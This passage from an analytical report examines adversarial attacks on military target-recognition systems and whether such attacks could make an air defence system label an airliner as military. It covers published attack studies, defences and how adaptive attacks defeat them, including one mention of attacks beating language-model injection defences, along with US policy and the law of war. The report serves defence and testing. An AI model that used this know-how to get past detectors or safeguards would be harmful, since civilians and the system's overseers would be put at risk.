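RAND concluded that AI adds no vulnerability to SAR that an enemy could exploit in the field, apart from direct tampering with image files. An enemy with suitable transmitters might put false information into a radar image, but that would deceive human analysts as well as software. Bright spots also attract attention, so they may lead a human reviewer or a second sensor to the place the enemy wanted to hide.

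RAND's conclusion goes beyond what it tested. The reflectors were simulated, and they were closer to ordinary interference than to adversarial examples in the strict sense. The recovery also depended on the deployer knowing what the enemy had done. RAND points out that this kind of attack works only once if the deployer discovers it, because retraining is easy. That is a serious drawback for an enemy who wants to hide a tank, but not for someone who wants to cause the destruction of one airliner and needs the attack to work only once.

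Purely digital attacks on radar classifiers work about as well as attacks on photographs. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, argue that most of this research assumes the adversary has too much access, either to the model itself or to the real radar images used to train it. Armed forces guard both closely, so the researchers, at China's National University of Defense Technology, tested an adversary who had only computer-generated radar images and trained a substitute model on them.

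Against eleven target models, the best attack's average success rate fell from about 80 per cent with real data to about 40 per cent with synthetic data. This supports RAND's suspicion that its black-box result was too favourable to the adversary. Peng and colleagues then developed a method that narrowed the gap without using real data, so keeping the data secret gives less protection than the first comparison suggests. They again counted any wrong label as a success. They also note that turning a digital change into something a radar would record requires detailed knowledge of the viewing geometry, the target's reflections and the radar's settings.

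These studies provide little evidence about airliners in flight. The datasets that RAND and others used show vehicles on the ground. An aircraft that moves while a SAR sensor is collecting echoes appears blurred or shifted in the image. Air defence radars that identify aircraft by the detail of their echoes work differently from SAR, and these studies did not test them.

### Several sensors at once

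RAND expected a combination of sensors to defeat most attacks, since a pattern printed to deceive a camera has no effect on radar. The TNO results also suggest this. But RAND warned against simply combining the sensors' outputs by vote, and used a fatal car accident to illustrate the risk.

In March 2018, an experimental Uber car with cameras, radar and a laser scanner killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tampered with anything. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software reclassified her at least six times, and each time it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. RAND interprets this to mean that an object unusual enough to confuse one sensor may confuse the others too, so a majority of sensors can be wrong. It recommends software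 that keeps a continuous record of each object even when the object's label changes.

The same applies when a camera suddenly labels an airliner a bomber. A system that started over with each new label would lose its record of the airliner's take-off and climb when that evidence was most useful.

RAND's third test, on intercepted speech, suggests another reason to doubt that an enemy would rely on adversarial examples. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered a speaker-recognition system's accuracy from 82 to 70 per cent, while a crude change to the signal lowered it to 32 per cent. The comparison was not quite even, because the sophisticated attack had been designed against a different kind of speech software. Most academic papers don't make this comparison at all. An adversary will choose the easiest method that works, so studies that test only adversarial examples cannot show that they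 are the most likely danger.

### Patches that give themselves away

A patch that fools one detector can still be easy to find with a second detector that looks for patches. Adam Van Etten tested this at In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works for American intelligence agencies. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, he reports that a model trained to find ten published patches scored 0.999 out of 1 when he pasted them into satellite images. The measure penalises both misses and false alarms.

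This was an easy test because the model had learned from the same ten patches. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) reported a harder test, with 24 new patches designed to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone pictures. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38. A patch detector trained on ten of them averaged 0.68 over all 24, so the patches were on average easier to detect than the uncovered vehicles. However, two patches scored only 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten thinks this was because they looked unlike anything the patch detector had learned, so it is unclear how many examples such a detector would need.

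A conspicuous patch is useless as camouflage, but it might still make the system mislabel an airliner, because the adversary does not need to hide the aircraft. The patch would fail only if the deployer had a patch detector or a person check the image, and held fire if either raised a warning.

### From hidden vehicles to a misread airliner

None of the studies described here tested an adversarial pattern on an aircraft in flight, and none measured how often an attack could make a recognition system identify an airliner as a military target. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret. The published evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns the opposite error.

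Some researchers did choose aircraft. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), an earlier TNO paper, used digital patches to hide aeroplanes from software that searches aerial images. One pattern worked on different types of aeroplane, and random patches of similar size had much less effect. The paper calls for a follow-up with real patches on recordings of planes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) also studied aircraft and aimed at physical attacks, but again to hide them from detectors that use overhead images.

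To hide an aircraft, an attacker has to lower the detector's confidence that anything is there, but making an airliner pass for a bomber requires keeping that confidence high while raising the score of one of a few military classes above all the others. Woo and Lee explicitly limit their attack to lowering confidence. Van Etten designed a few patches to change the label, for example from car to truck, but he reports only the overall fall in the detector's score, not how often it assigned a particular wrong label. Both he and RAND leave false positives to future work.

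Goodfellow and colleagues found that targeted attacks were harder than untargeted ones on photographs, and there is no reason to expect them to be easier on aerial images. An attack on an airliner in flight would also have to work from below or from the side, at changing distances and in changing light, and RAND's patches failed under much smaller changes. In most of these studies the adversary alters its own vehicle, which it has time to prepare and test, whereas an airliner belongs to someone else and is inspected by ground crews. On this evidence, a printed pattern seems unlikely to make a distant system reliably report an airliner as a military aircraft.

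Tampering with the image inside the system is more plausible technically. TNO's pattern worked across distances and viewing angles because it was inserted directly into the image, where the air between the target and the sensor couldn't degrade it. An attacker would need access to the model and the video, which depends more on the deployer's security than on the recognition model.

Both judgements could change, because the detectors in these experiments were already old when they were tested. Woo and Lee's 2026 study and TNO's 2024 study both tested attacks on YOLOv3, which dates from 2018, and RAND's flight test used a design from 2015. Newer detectors may resist these attacks better or have weaknesses of their own. RAND recommends that the Pentagon reproduce published attacks, in simulation or with real objects, to find out which ones matter. For airliners, a useful test would use a model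 trained on both civil and military aircraft and count how often an attack makes it label a civil aircraft as military.

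## Defences and how well they hold, 2017 to 2026

RAND's printed patches failed in the air because the camera could not resolve them, rather than because of any defence in the model. Deployers cannot rely on distance for protection, especially against an intruder who alters the image inside the system. They can train the model to resist altered images, look for signs of tampering, compare sensors, or require a person to confirm the target. Each measure helps in some conditions but also reduces accuracy, takes time or lets some attackers through.

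### Training on altered images

Adversarial training shows the network altered images together with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as one search inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the training penalty. The inner search is for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that raises the penalty most. The outer search adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case penalty.

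Suppose a network gives a picture of an airliner a 0.9 probability of being an airliner. The penalty is about 0.1, so ordinary training would barely adjust the weights. If a permitted change to the picture cuts the probability to 0.1, the penalty rises to about 2.3, and adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce that penalty.

Mądry and colleagues tested their network on small CIFAR-10 photographs altered by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range. It classified 45.8 per cent of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 3.5 per cent for an ordinary network. On unaltered photographs, its accuracy was 87.3 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the ordinary network.

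Progress since then has been slow. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74 per cent on the same test with a much larger network and far more training data. *MeanSparse* (2024) raised the figure to about 75 per cent, and reported 62 per cent on ImageNet with changes half as large. Later models may do better, but at those rates an informed attacker could still cause an error on about one small photograph in four. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that accuracy on the small-photograph test would level off near 90 per cent, roughly where people do, because some altered pictures no longer look like the original object.

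These percentages count any wrong label as a failure and cover only faint changes within the chosen limit. A network hardened against faint changes may still mislabel an image that contains a conspicuous patch.

The results on radar images are less encouraging. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, trained networks at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to distinguish four simple shapes, such as a cone and a cylinder, in 715,000 simulated SAR images. For adversarial training, they altered the simulated radar signal rather than the pixels of the resulting image, which is closer to changing what a radar would receive. They also tried "similarity" training, which rewards a network for representing two targets similarly if they share a class, size and orientation.

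| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Smallest misleading change, as a share of the image's strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 2.01% |
| Similarity | 92.1% | 2.04% |
| Adversarial | 87.1% | 2.13% |
| Adversarial and similarity | 88.9% | 2.24% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and made the network only about 6 per cent harder to mislead. That gain is about as large as the variation between rounds of testing, so it could be partly due to chance. The lower accuracy could also endanger airliners without any adversary, because the model makes more ordinary mistakes.

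### Guarantees within a fixed distance

Adversarial training offers no proof that a stronger attack will fail. Certified robustness does, within a stated limit. The certified radius of an image is a distance $R$ within which no change, however clever, can alter the model's answer:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 \le R.$$

The size $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

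Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such radii for large networks. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the network gives most often. If at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get that label, and $p$ is more than one half, then

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

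where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a share of 84 per cent gives a radius of about 0.25, and a share of 97.7 per cent gives about 0.5. The guarantee works because a small change to the original image can shift the vote among its noisy copies only by a limited amount.

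On ImageNet, the method gave the correct label with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 for 49 per cent of pictures. That radius is small. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 pixel values, so a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of about 1.7, which is outside that radius.

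Other certificates deal with patches. *PatchCleanser* (2022) covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the answer changes. It certified the correct label for about 62 per cent of ImageNet pictures against any square patch covering 2 per cent of the image, but the guarantee does not extend to larger patches.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. If a model mistakes an unaltered airliner for a bomber, the method may certify that mistake as stable. Computing the radius takes time. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which would be a lot of computation for a system tracking many aircraft.

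### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most published defences have no certificate. Their designers support them by showing that known attacks fail, which is weak evidence because a defence is usually built to stop the attacks its designers already know. The useful test is an adaptive attack, which someone designs after studying the defence.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) applied this test to ten methods for spotting altered images and got past all ten. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by hiding the gradient, which tells an attacker which way to change each pixel. Rounding pixel values, for example, can hide it by making tiny changes seem to have no effect. The network's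 weakness is still there, and an attacker can find it by using a smooth approximation of the hidden step. Six of the seven failed completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was among the defences that held up.

Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations, but these attacks were often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented 13 more published defences, most of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. Designers are at a disadvantage in testing their own defences because they want them to succeed.

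The pattern has continued with newer systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences meant to stop people manipulating language models through text. Adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Text attacks differ from image attacks, but the original evaluations had the same flaw.

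Testing a defence against an attacker who knows the system comes closer to measuring the defence itself, because the result of a test against an uninformed attacker also depends on how good that attacker was. TNO's researchers considered an attack with full knowledge unlikely, since an enemy would rarely know a military system that well. But a deployer may use a weapon for decades, during which an enemy can capture one or steal its software. Even without either, an attack developed on a substitute model sometimes works on the real one.

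### Flagging suspicious images

A deployer can try to detect altered images instead of making the model resist them. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a detector for radar images. It uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of just one. The system classifies an image several times with different weights drawn from those ranges. If the results conflict, the image is probably unlike anything in the training data.

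The alarm measures this conflict as

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(q_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the set of class probabilities from run $t$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally.

Suppose two runs both give "bomber" and "transport" 50 per cent each. The average has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each run, so $I$ is 0. The image is ambiguous, but the runs give the same probabilities. Now suppose one run gives "bomber" 100 per cent and the other gives "transport" 100 per cent. The average is again 50–50, but each run has an entropy of 0, so $I$ is 1 bit, which triggers the alarm. A single softmax score could not distinguish these two cases.

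Ye and colleagues tested the alarm on radar images of ten kinds of army vehicle. The attacks added small simulated reflectors to the vehicles and, without an alarm, cut the accuracy of three classifiers from at least 97 per cent to between 8 and 48 per cent. When set to flag 10 per cent of unaltered images by mistake, the alarm caught 66 to 86 per cent of altered ones. When set to flag 20 per cent by mistake, it caught 81 to 92 per cent.

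The test favoured the defence in two ways. Ye and colleagues set each threshold using examples of the same attack they then tested, and nobody designed an attack to get past the alarm. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 also relied on disagreement between randomly varied versions of a network. It forced them to make larger changes than the others did, but they still got past it. The alarm for radar images might do better, since an attacker who can only add reflectors has less freedom than one who can alter every pixel, but only an adaptive test could show whether it does.

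### One real alarm in 2,500

Even if the alarm works as well in the field as it did in the laboratory, rare attacks create a serious problem. Half of the images in the test were altered, so with 80 per cent of altered images caught and 20 per cent false alarms, four alarms in five would have been real. In the field, almost all images are genuine. Suppose an adversary has altered one image in 10,000. The same rates applied to a million images give these results:

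| | Altered images | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 80 | 199,980 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 799,920 |

The system raises 200,060 alarms, of which 80 are real. In general, if $b$ is the share of images that are altered, $t$ the share of those that the alarm catches and $f$ its false alarm rate,

$$P(\text{altered}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{tb}{tb+f(1-b)} = \frac{0.8\times 0.0001}{0.8\times 0.0001 + 0.2\times 0.9999} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}500}.$$

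Two mistakes made up a large share of Patriot's engagements in 2003 for the same reason. The stricter threshold helps only a little, because with a 10 per cent false alarm rate, between one in 1,160 and one in 1,520 alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the alarm would have to go off for only about one in 12,500 unaltered images while still catching 80 per cent of altered ones. Each of the tests by Ye and colleagues included 500 unaltered images, too few to measure a rate that low.

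A deployer can raise the share of alarms that are real by checking only the images that the system has labelled as a military target and that a crew might act on. Altered images should be more common in that group if an adversary wants to cause a shootdown. If one in 100 images in the group were altered, about one alarm in 26 would be real.

Most alarms would still be false, but that may be tolerable if an alarm only requires the unit to check a second source before firing. With a 20 per cent false alarm rate, though, the unit would also delay firing on one in five real attackers, and the delay could kill the crew if the attacker is a missile seconds away. A deployer might accept the delay around a civil airport in peacetime but not during a missile attack.

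Silence from the alarm is not proof of safety either. At these rates it misses one altered image in five.

### Comparing sensors and moments

RAND recommended combining sensors but warned against using a simple vote to combine their results. How much a second sensor helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's, and on what the unit does when the two sensors disagree.

Suppose a camera and a radar each mistake one airliner in 100 for a bomber. If their errors are independent, both misidentify the same airliner one time in 10,000. If half of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, such as an airliner type missing from both sets of training images, both are wrong for at least one airliner in 200, about 50 times as often.

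The firing rule matters just as much. If the sensors' errors are independent and the unit treats an aircraft as hostile when either sensor reports a bomber, adding the second sensor nearly doubles the number of airliners treated as hostile, from 100 in 10,000 to 199. If the unit holds fire unless both report a bomber, the number falls to one, but the unit misses more attackers. If each sensor recognises 95 per cent of real bombers, both will recognise the same bomber only about 90 per cent of the time.

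If an attack deceives the camera every time, the combined error rate rises from one in 10,000 to the radar's own rate of one in 100. Fusion still stops the attack 99 times in 100, but only because the radar classifies the aircraft independently. A network that merges the raw data from both sensors may learn to rely mostly on one of them, and an attack on that sensor could then determine the result.

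Sensors can also share errors unrelated to recognition, because radar data is often used to aim a camera. If the radar gives the wrong direction, as Iran said happened when its missile unit shot down the Ukrainian airliner in 2020, the camera may be pointed at a different aircraft or at empty sky.

A system can check whether its label for an aircraft stays the same across later images, rather than relying on a second sensor. An airliner cannot turn into a bomber in flight, so a sudden change of label is a reason to doubt the new one. This check fails if the attack has worked since the camera first saw the aircraft, because the false label never changes. Images from different angles provide a better check than successive video frames, but they take longer to collect, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres during a ten-second wait.

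### Asking a person to confirm

The last check before launch is usually a person, who is prone to the same automation bias that the Patriot crews showed in 2003. False alarms make this worse. An operator who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 42 hours to find a real one, and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before then.

Ye and colleagues tried to help operators by highlighting the parts of the radar image that most influenced the classifier. Marking 50 of the more than 7,700 pixels covered between 55 and 91 per cent of the added reflectors, depending on the attack and the network. But the method marks the same number of pixels in every image, altered or not, so an operator looking into a false alarm would also see suspicious spots. Ye and colleagues did not test whether the marks helped people make better decisions.

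An operator's confirmation is a separate check only if the operator has evidence from outside the software, such as a usable picture, a live feed of civil flights or a call to air traffic control, rather than just an icon showing the software's own classification. It also helps if operators judge the evidence before they see the software's label, so that they cannot simply agree with it. Both measures take time, and the operator must have the authority to hold fire while waiting.

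American doctrine may be moving towards less human confirmation of strikes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The principles describe a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. At present, a person starts them. In the doctrine, the Pentagon also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always "in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If the change happens, a person who now has to approve a strike would instead have to notice an error and stop the strike.

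### What a tester should demand

None of these defences is reliable enough to use without checking that it works, so protecting airliners depends heavily on testing. An overall accuracy figure is not enough, because a model that labels all 100 airliners in a 10,000-image test set as bombers can still score 99 per cent. Testers should therefore include many civil aircraft, covering the types, angles, distances and weather that the system will encounter, and report separately how often it labels them as military.

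They also need a large number of them. If a system makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, the highest error rate $e$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A perfect score on 300 airliners shows only that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. Patriot engaged about one friendly flight in 20,000 in 2003. Showing that a new system does better would take about 60,000 flights without a mistake. Three hundred video frames of one aircraft are closer to one trial than to 300. Simulation can provide more trials, but RAND's patches worked in digital tests and failed outdoors, so digital results need checking against real flights.

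The test should include aircraft that were not in the training data, to see whether the system labels them "unknown" or assigns them to a military class. It should also include cases where other evidence is missing, such as an airliner that is off its route and silent, because a false label does the most harm in those cases.

The deployer should then have a red team, a group employed to act as the adversary, attack the complete system. The team should know how the defences work and have time to adapt to them. It should try crude methods as well as sophisticated ones, and count how often an attack makes the system classify a civil aircraft as military.

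Finally, the tester should check what the system does when a target's identity is uncertain. The safe default is to hold fire when sensors disagree, an alarm sounds or a data link fails. An enemy might exploit that by deliberately causing these conditions, so a unit defending itself against missiles may need a different setting. That exception should end when the missile threat does, because civil aircraft may still be flying nearby.

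DARPA's GARD programme worked on this problem for several years. Its best-known public products are testing tools, including Armory, a platform for running attacks against defended models, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. GARD's researchers also contributed to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences. These standard tools make it easier to repeat a published attack, but they cannot replace people who adapt an attack to one particular system.

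DARPA's follow-up programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), addresses that gap. It aims to build a red team that attacks AI in ground and air systems under operational conditions. Public descriptions cover its aims but not its results. The team's success rates would be better evidence than anything in the open literature, although the Pentagon would have good reasons to keep them secret.

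### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Federation of American Scientists reported that the original edition already listed spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. That edition defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, which would cover an airliner shot down because it was falsely labelled a military target.

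The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The armed services must make any AI in these weapons resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing, and must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests. As written, the directive comes close to requiring an adaptive red team.

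The directive requires officials to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but gives no figures. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. A weapon must stop or ask its operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, such as a set time and area. This rule would not protect an airliner that the system misidentified with high confidence, because the error would not trigger either response.

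The directive requires three senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks on bases, ships and other crewed platforms. This exemption appears to cover air defences such as Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. The weapons most likely to encounter an airliner can therefore skip the senior officials' review, though they must still undergo the tests.

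It is also unclear how much recognition software the directive covers. It applies to weapon systems, so a program that only labels aircraft for a crew might fall outside it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would help protect airliners, because a false label can lead to a shootdown whether or not the software that produced it controls the launcher.

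On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. As of late October, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update. The memorandum also gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, but parts of those may stay classified. The memorandum's stated aims include both faster adoption and rigorous testing, and the new directive will have to balance the two.

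Practice seems to fall short of existing policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The survey covered officials in charge of ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because monitoring should catch attacks that appear after a system is fielded.

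The Pentagon is also speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an order of 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must also grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay, which is reasonable when drones are attacking their troops. But a newly discovered way to deceive a recognition model can make the model unsafe without any change to the weapon, and officials would need to retest after such a discovery.

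## Who is legally responsible, 2020 to 2026

The Pentagon's directive covers the deployer's duty to field weapons that resist deception, but the adversary has legal duties too. During a war, an adversary could alter the sensor input to a deployer's air defence system so that the system labels an airliner a bomber and the deployer's crew fires. Lawyers disagree on whether the attacker would be the deployer, which launched the missile, or the adversary, which caused the mistake.

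Most of the duties that protect civilians in war fall on the attacker, so who counts as the attacker affects how both sides should behave beforehand. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, found no binding rule written for adversarial examples, so lawyers have to apply general rules to them. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), he warns that while the law is unclear, each party may call the other the attacker, and neither will take precautions.

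### The rules on attacks, deception and civil aircraft

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but many of the same rules bind non-members as customary law.

The principle of distinction requires each side to direct its operations only at military objectives, never at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The attacker must also take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to check that the target is military and cancelling the attack if it turns out not to be.

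*Scenario 27* in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of worked legal problems, explains that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A battery crew with ten seconds to decide therefore has to check less than one with ten minutes, and a simple error of judgment does not breach the rule. These duties apply to air defence crews too, because Additional Protocol I counts defensive violence against an enemy as an attack.

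Even when it is not attacking, a party must also take constant care to spare civilians in every military operation and do what it feasibly can to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of the fighting.

Lawyers widely accept that an operation can be an attack because of its effects, even if its means are not violent. They developed this reading for cyber operations, such as one that cuts off a hospital's electricity and kills patients in intensive care. On the same reasoning, deceiving a target recognition system with a printed pattern or an altered image file could be an attack if whoever does it can reasonably expect it to cause deaths.

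Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful. Article 37 permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, provided they break no other rule. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. Making an airliner look like a bomber is not perfidy, because it hides a protected status instead of faking one. If the deception is unlawful, it is because it endangers the passengers.

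After the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines 007, ICAO's members added a separate rule, Article 3 bis, to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under the article, adopted in 1984 and in force since 1998, States must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and must not endanger the people on board when they intercept one. It does not change States' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence. The article is especially important in peacetime, when IHL does not apply.

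In May 2025, ICAO's Council found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under international air law in the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The missile crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, so the finding suggests that a mistake about the target does not excuse the State responsible. Article 3 bis applies less clearly to a State that deceives another State's weapon, because the deceiving State could argue that it never used a weapon.

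### Taking over a weapon, or turning it aside

The *Oslo Manual* (2020), an expert group's statement of the law on newer forms of warfare, gives the most direct guidance but is not binding. Under the manual, a person who takes control of an enemy weapon is responsible for what it then does, to the extent and for the duration of that control. For example, a hacker who steers a captured drone into a crowd is responsible for attacking the crowd.

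Someone who deceives a recognition system has only partial control of the weapon. The manual's commentary, as summarised by Kwik, divides such interference into three cases. A hacker who knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon fire at a target, or a kind of target, of the hacker's choosing takes on the attacker's responsibilities. So does a hacker who intends the weapon to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. A hacker who only foresees that the enemy's fire will become indiscriminate does not become the attacker, but probably breaches the duty of constant care. According to the manual, when two sides are struggling for control of a weapon, it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

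William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, uses the term "parry" for interference in which a defender turns violence away from the intended target without choosing a new one. In Boothby's view, the defender does not become the attacker, because it is not using the enemy's missile as its own weapon.

He returned to the subject in August 2026 in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, published on Articles of War, a blog on the law of war at West Point. He sees a strong argument that a State becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to do harm, but he finds it hard to describe merely deflecting a missile as an attack. He expects many cases between these two in which it will be difficult to tell the attacker from the victim. Van Benthem argues in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) that sending a missile back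 at the enemy is itself an attack. The Cyber Law Toolkit also treats this as an attack, even when the defender only wanted to save its own civilians.

When a defender parries a missile, the enemy has already decided to fire, and the defender only changes where the missile goes. If an adversary diverts a missile that the deployer launched at a real bomber, and the missile hits an airliner, that may be a parry. "Parry" is a poor description if the deployer would not have fired without the false label, because the adversary has then created the violence.

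Diverted weapons are already causing disputes. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* describes three drones that crossed from Russia into Latvia on 7 May 2026, one of which exploded at an oil storage facility and damaged empty tanks. The drones were Ukrainian, and Russian electronic warfare had probably sent them off course. Latvia delivered its formal protest to Russia, but a single protest is weak evidence of what States believe the law to be. Boothby treats it as an open question whether the State that fired a weapon, the State that deflected it, or both have used force against a third country. Articles of War's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* notes that lawyers have paid limited attention to how IHL regulates jamming and spoofing, although both are common on current battlefields.

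### Kwik's framework

Kwik decides whether a deception is an attack by asking what the adversary wanted and what harm it could foresee. He borrows three states of mind from criminal law and applies them to five strategies. An adversary acts purposely if it aims to cause the harm, knowingly if it is virtually certain the harm will follow, and recklessly if it thinks the harm very likely and goes ahead anyway.

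| Strategy | What the adversary wants the system to do | Is it the adversary's attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Fire on the deployer's own forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Agnostic false positive | Waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if the adversary can foresee deaths or damage |
| False negative | Miss the adversary's forces | Usually not, though a broad definition of attack might include serious harm to the deployer's military capacity |
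| Random drop | Become less accurate in any way | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

An adversary might trick a system into targeting civilians to break the population's morale or discredit the deployer. Kwik gives a fictional example in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024). A vendor in an occupied town hands out turtle figurines with a pattern that makes the occupier's automatic guns classify them as rifles. The guns kill dozens of people on their way home from the market, and public outrage forces the occupier to withdraw the weapons. Athalye and colleagues had earlier printed a turtle that a real classifier mistook for a rifle.

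Kwik concludes that the adversary that employed the vendor attacked the villagers, even though someone else fired the shots. An operation counts as an attack if it has violent effects, and this one was meant to kill the villagers. Since they were civilians, the attack was illegal whatever military advantage it brought, and the people behind it might be guilty of a war crime.

If an adversary deceives a system into targeting its deployer's own forces (a military false positive), this is also the adversary's attack. It may be lawful, because those forces are a legitimate target for the adversary. The adversary must still take the precautions required of an attacker to protect nearby civilians, such as triggering the deception only when few are present.

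In an agnostic false positive, the adversary only wants the enemy to shoot at something else. Kwik's example is the false intelligence Britain fed Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain wanted the bombs to miss their military targets, though it presumably did not want those homes destroyed.

Kwik departs from the Oslo Manual in such cases. He thinks an adversary that foresees indiscriminate fire should have an attacker's duties even if it does not intend that result. He reasons that even a careful deployer may be unable to detect an adversarial example before it takes effect, so if the duties stay with the deployer, nobody who knows about the danger has to take precautions.

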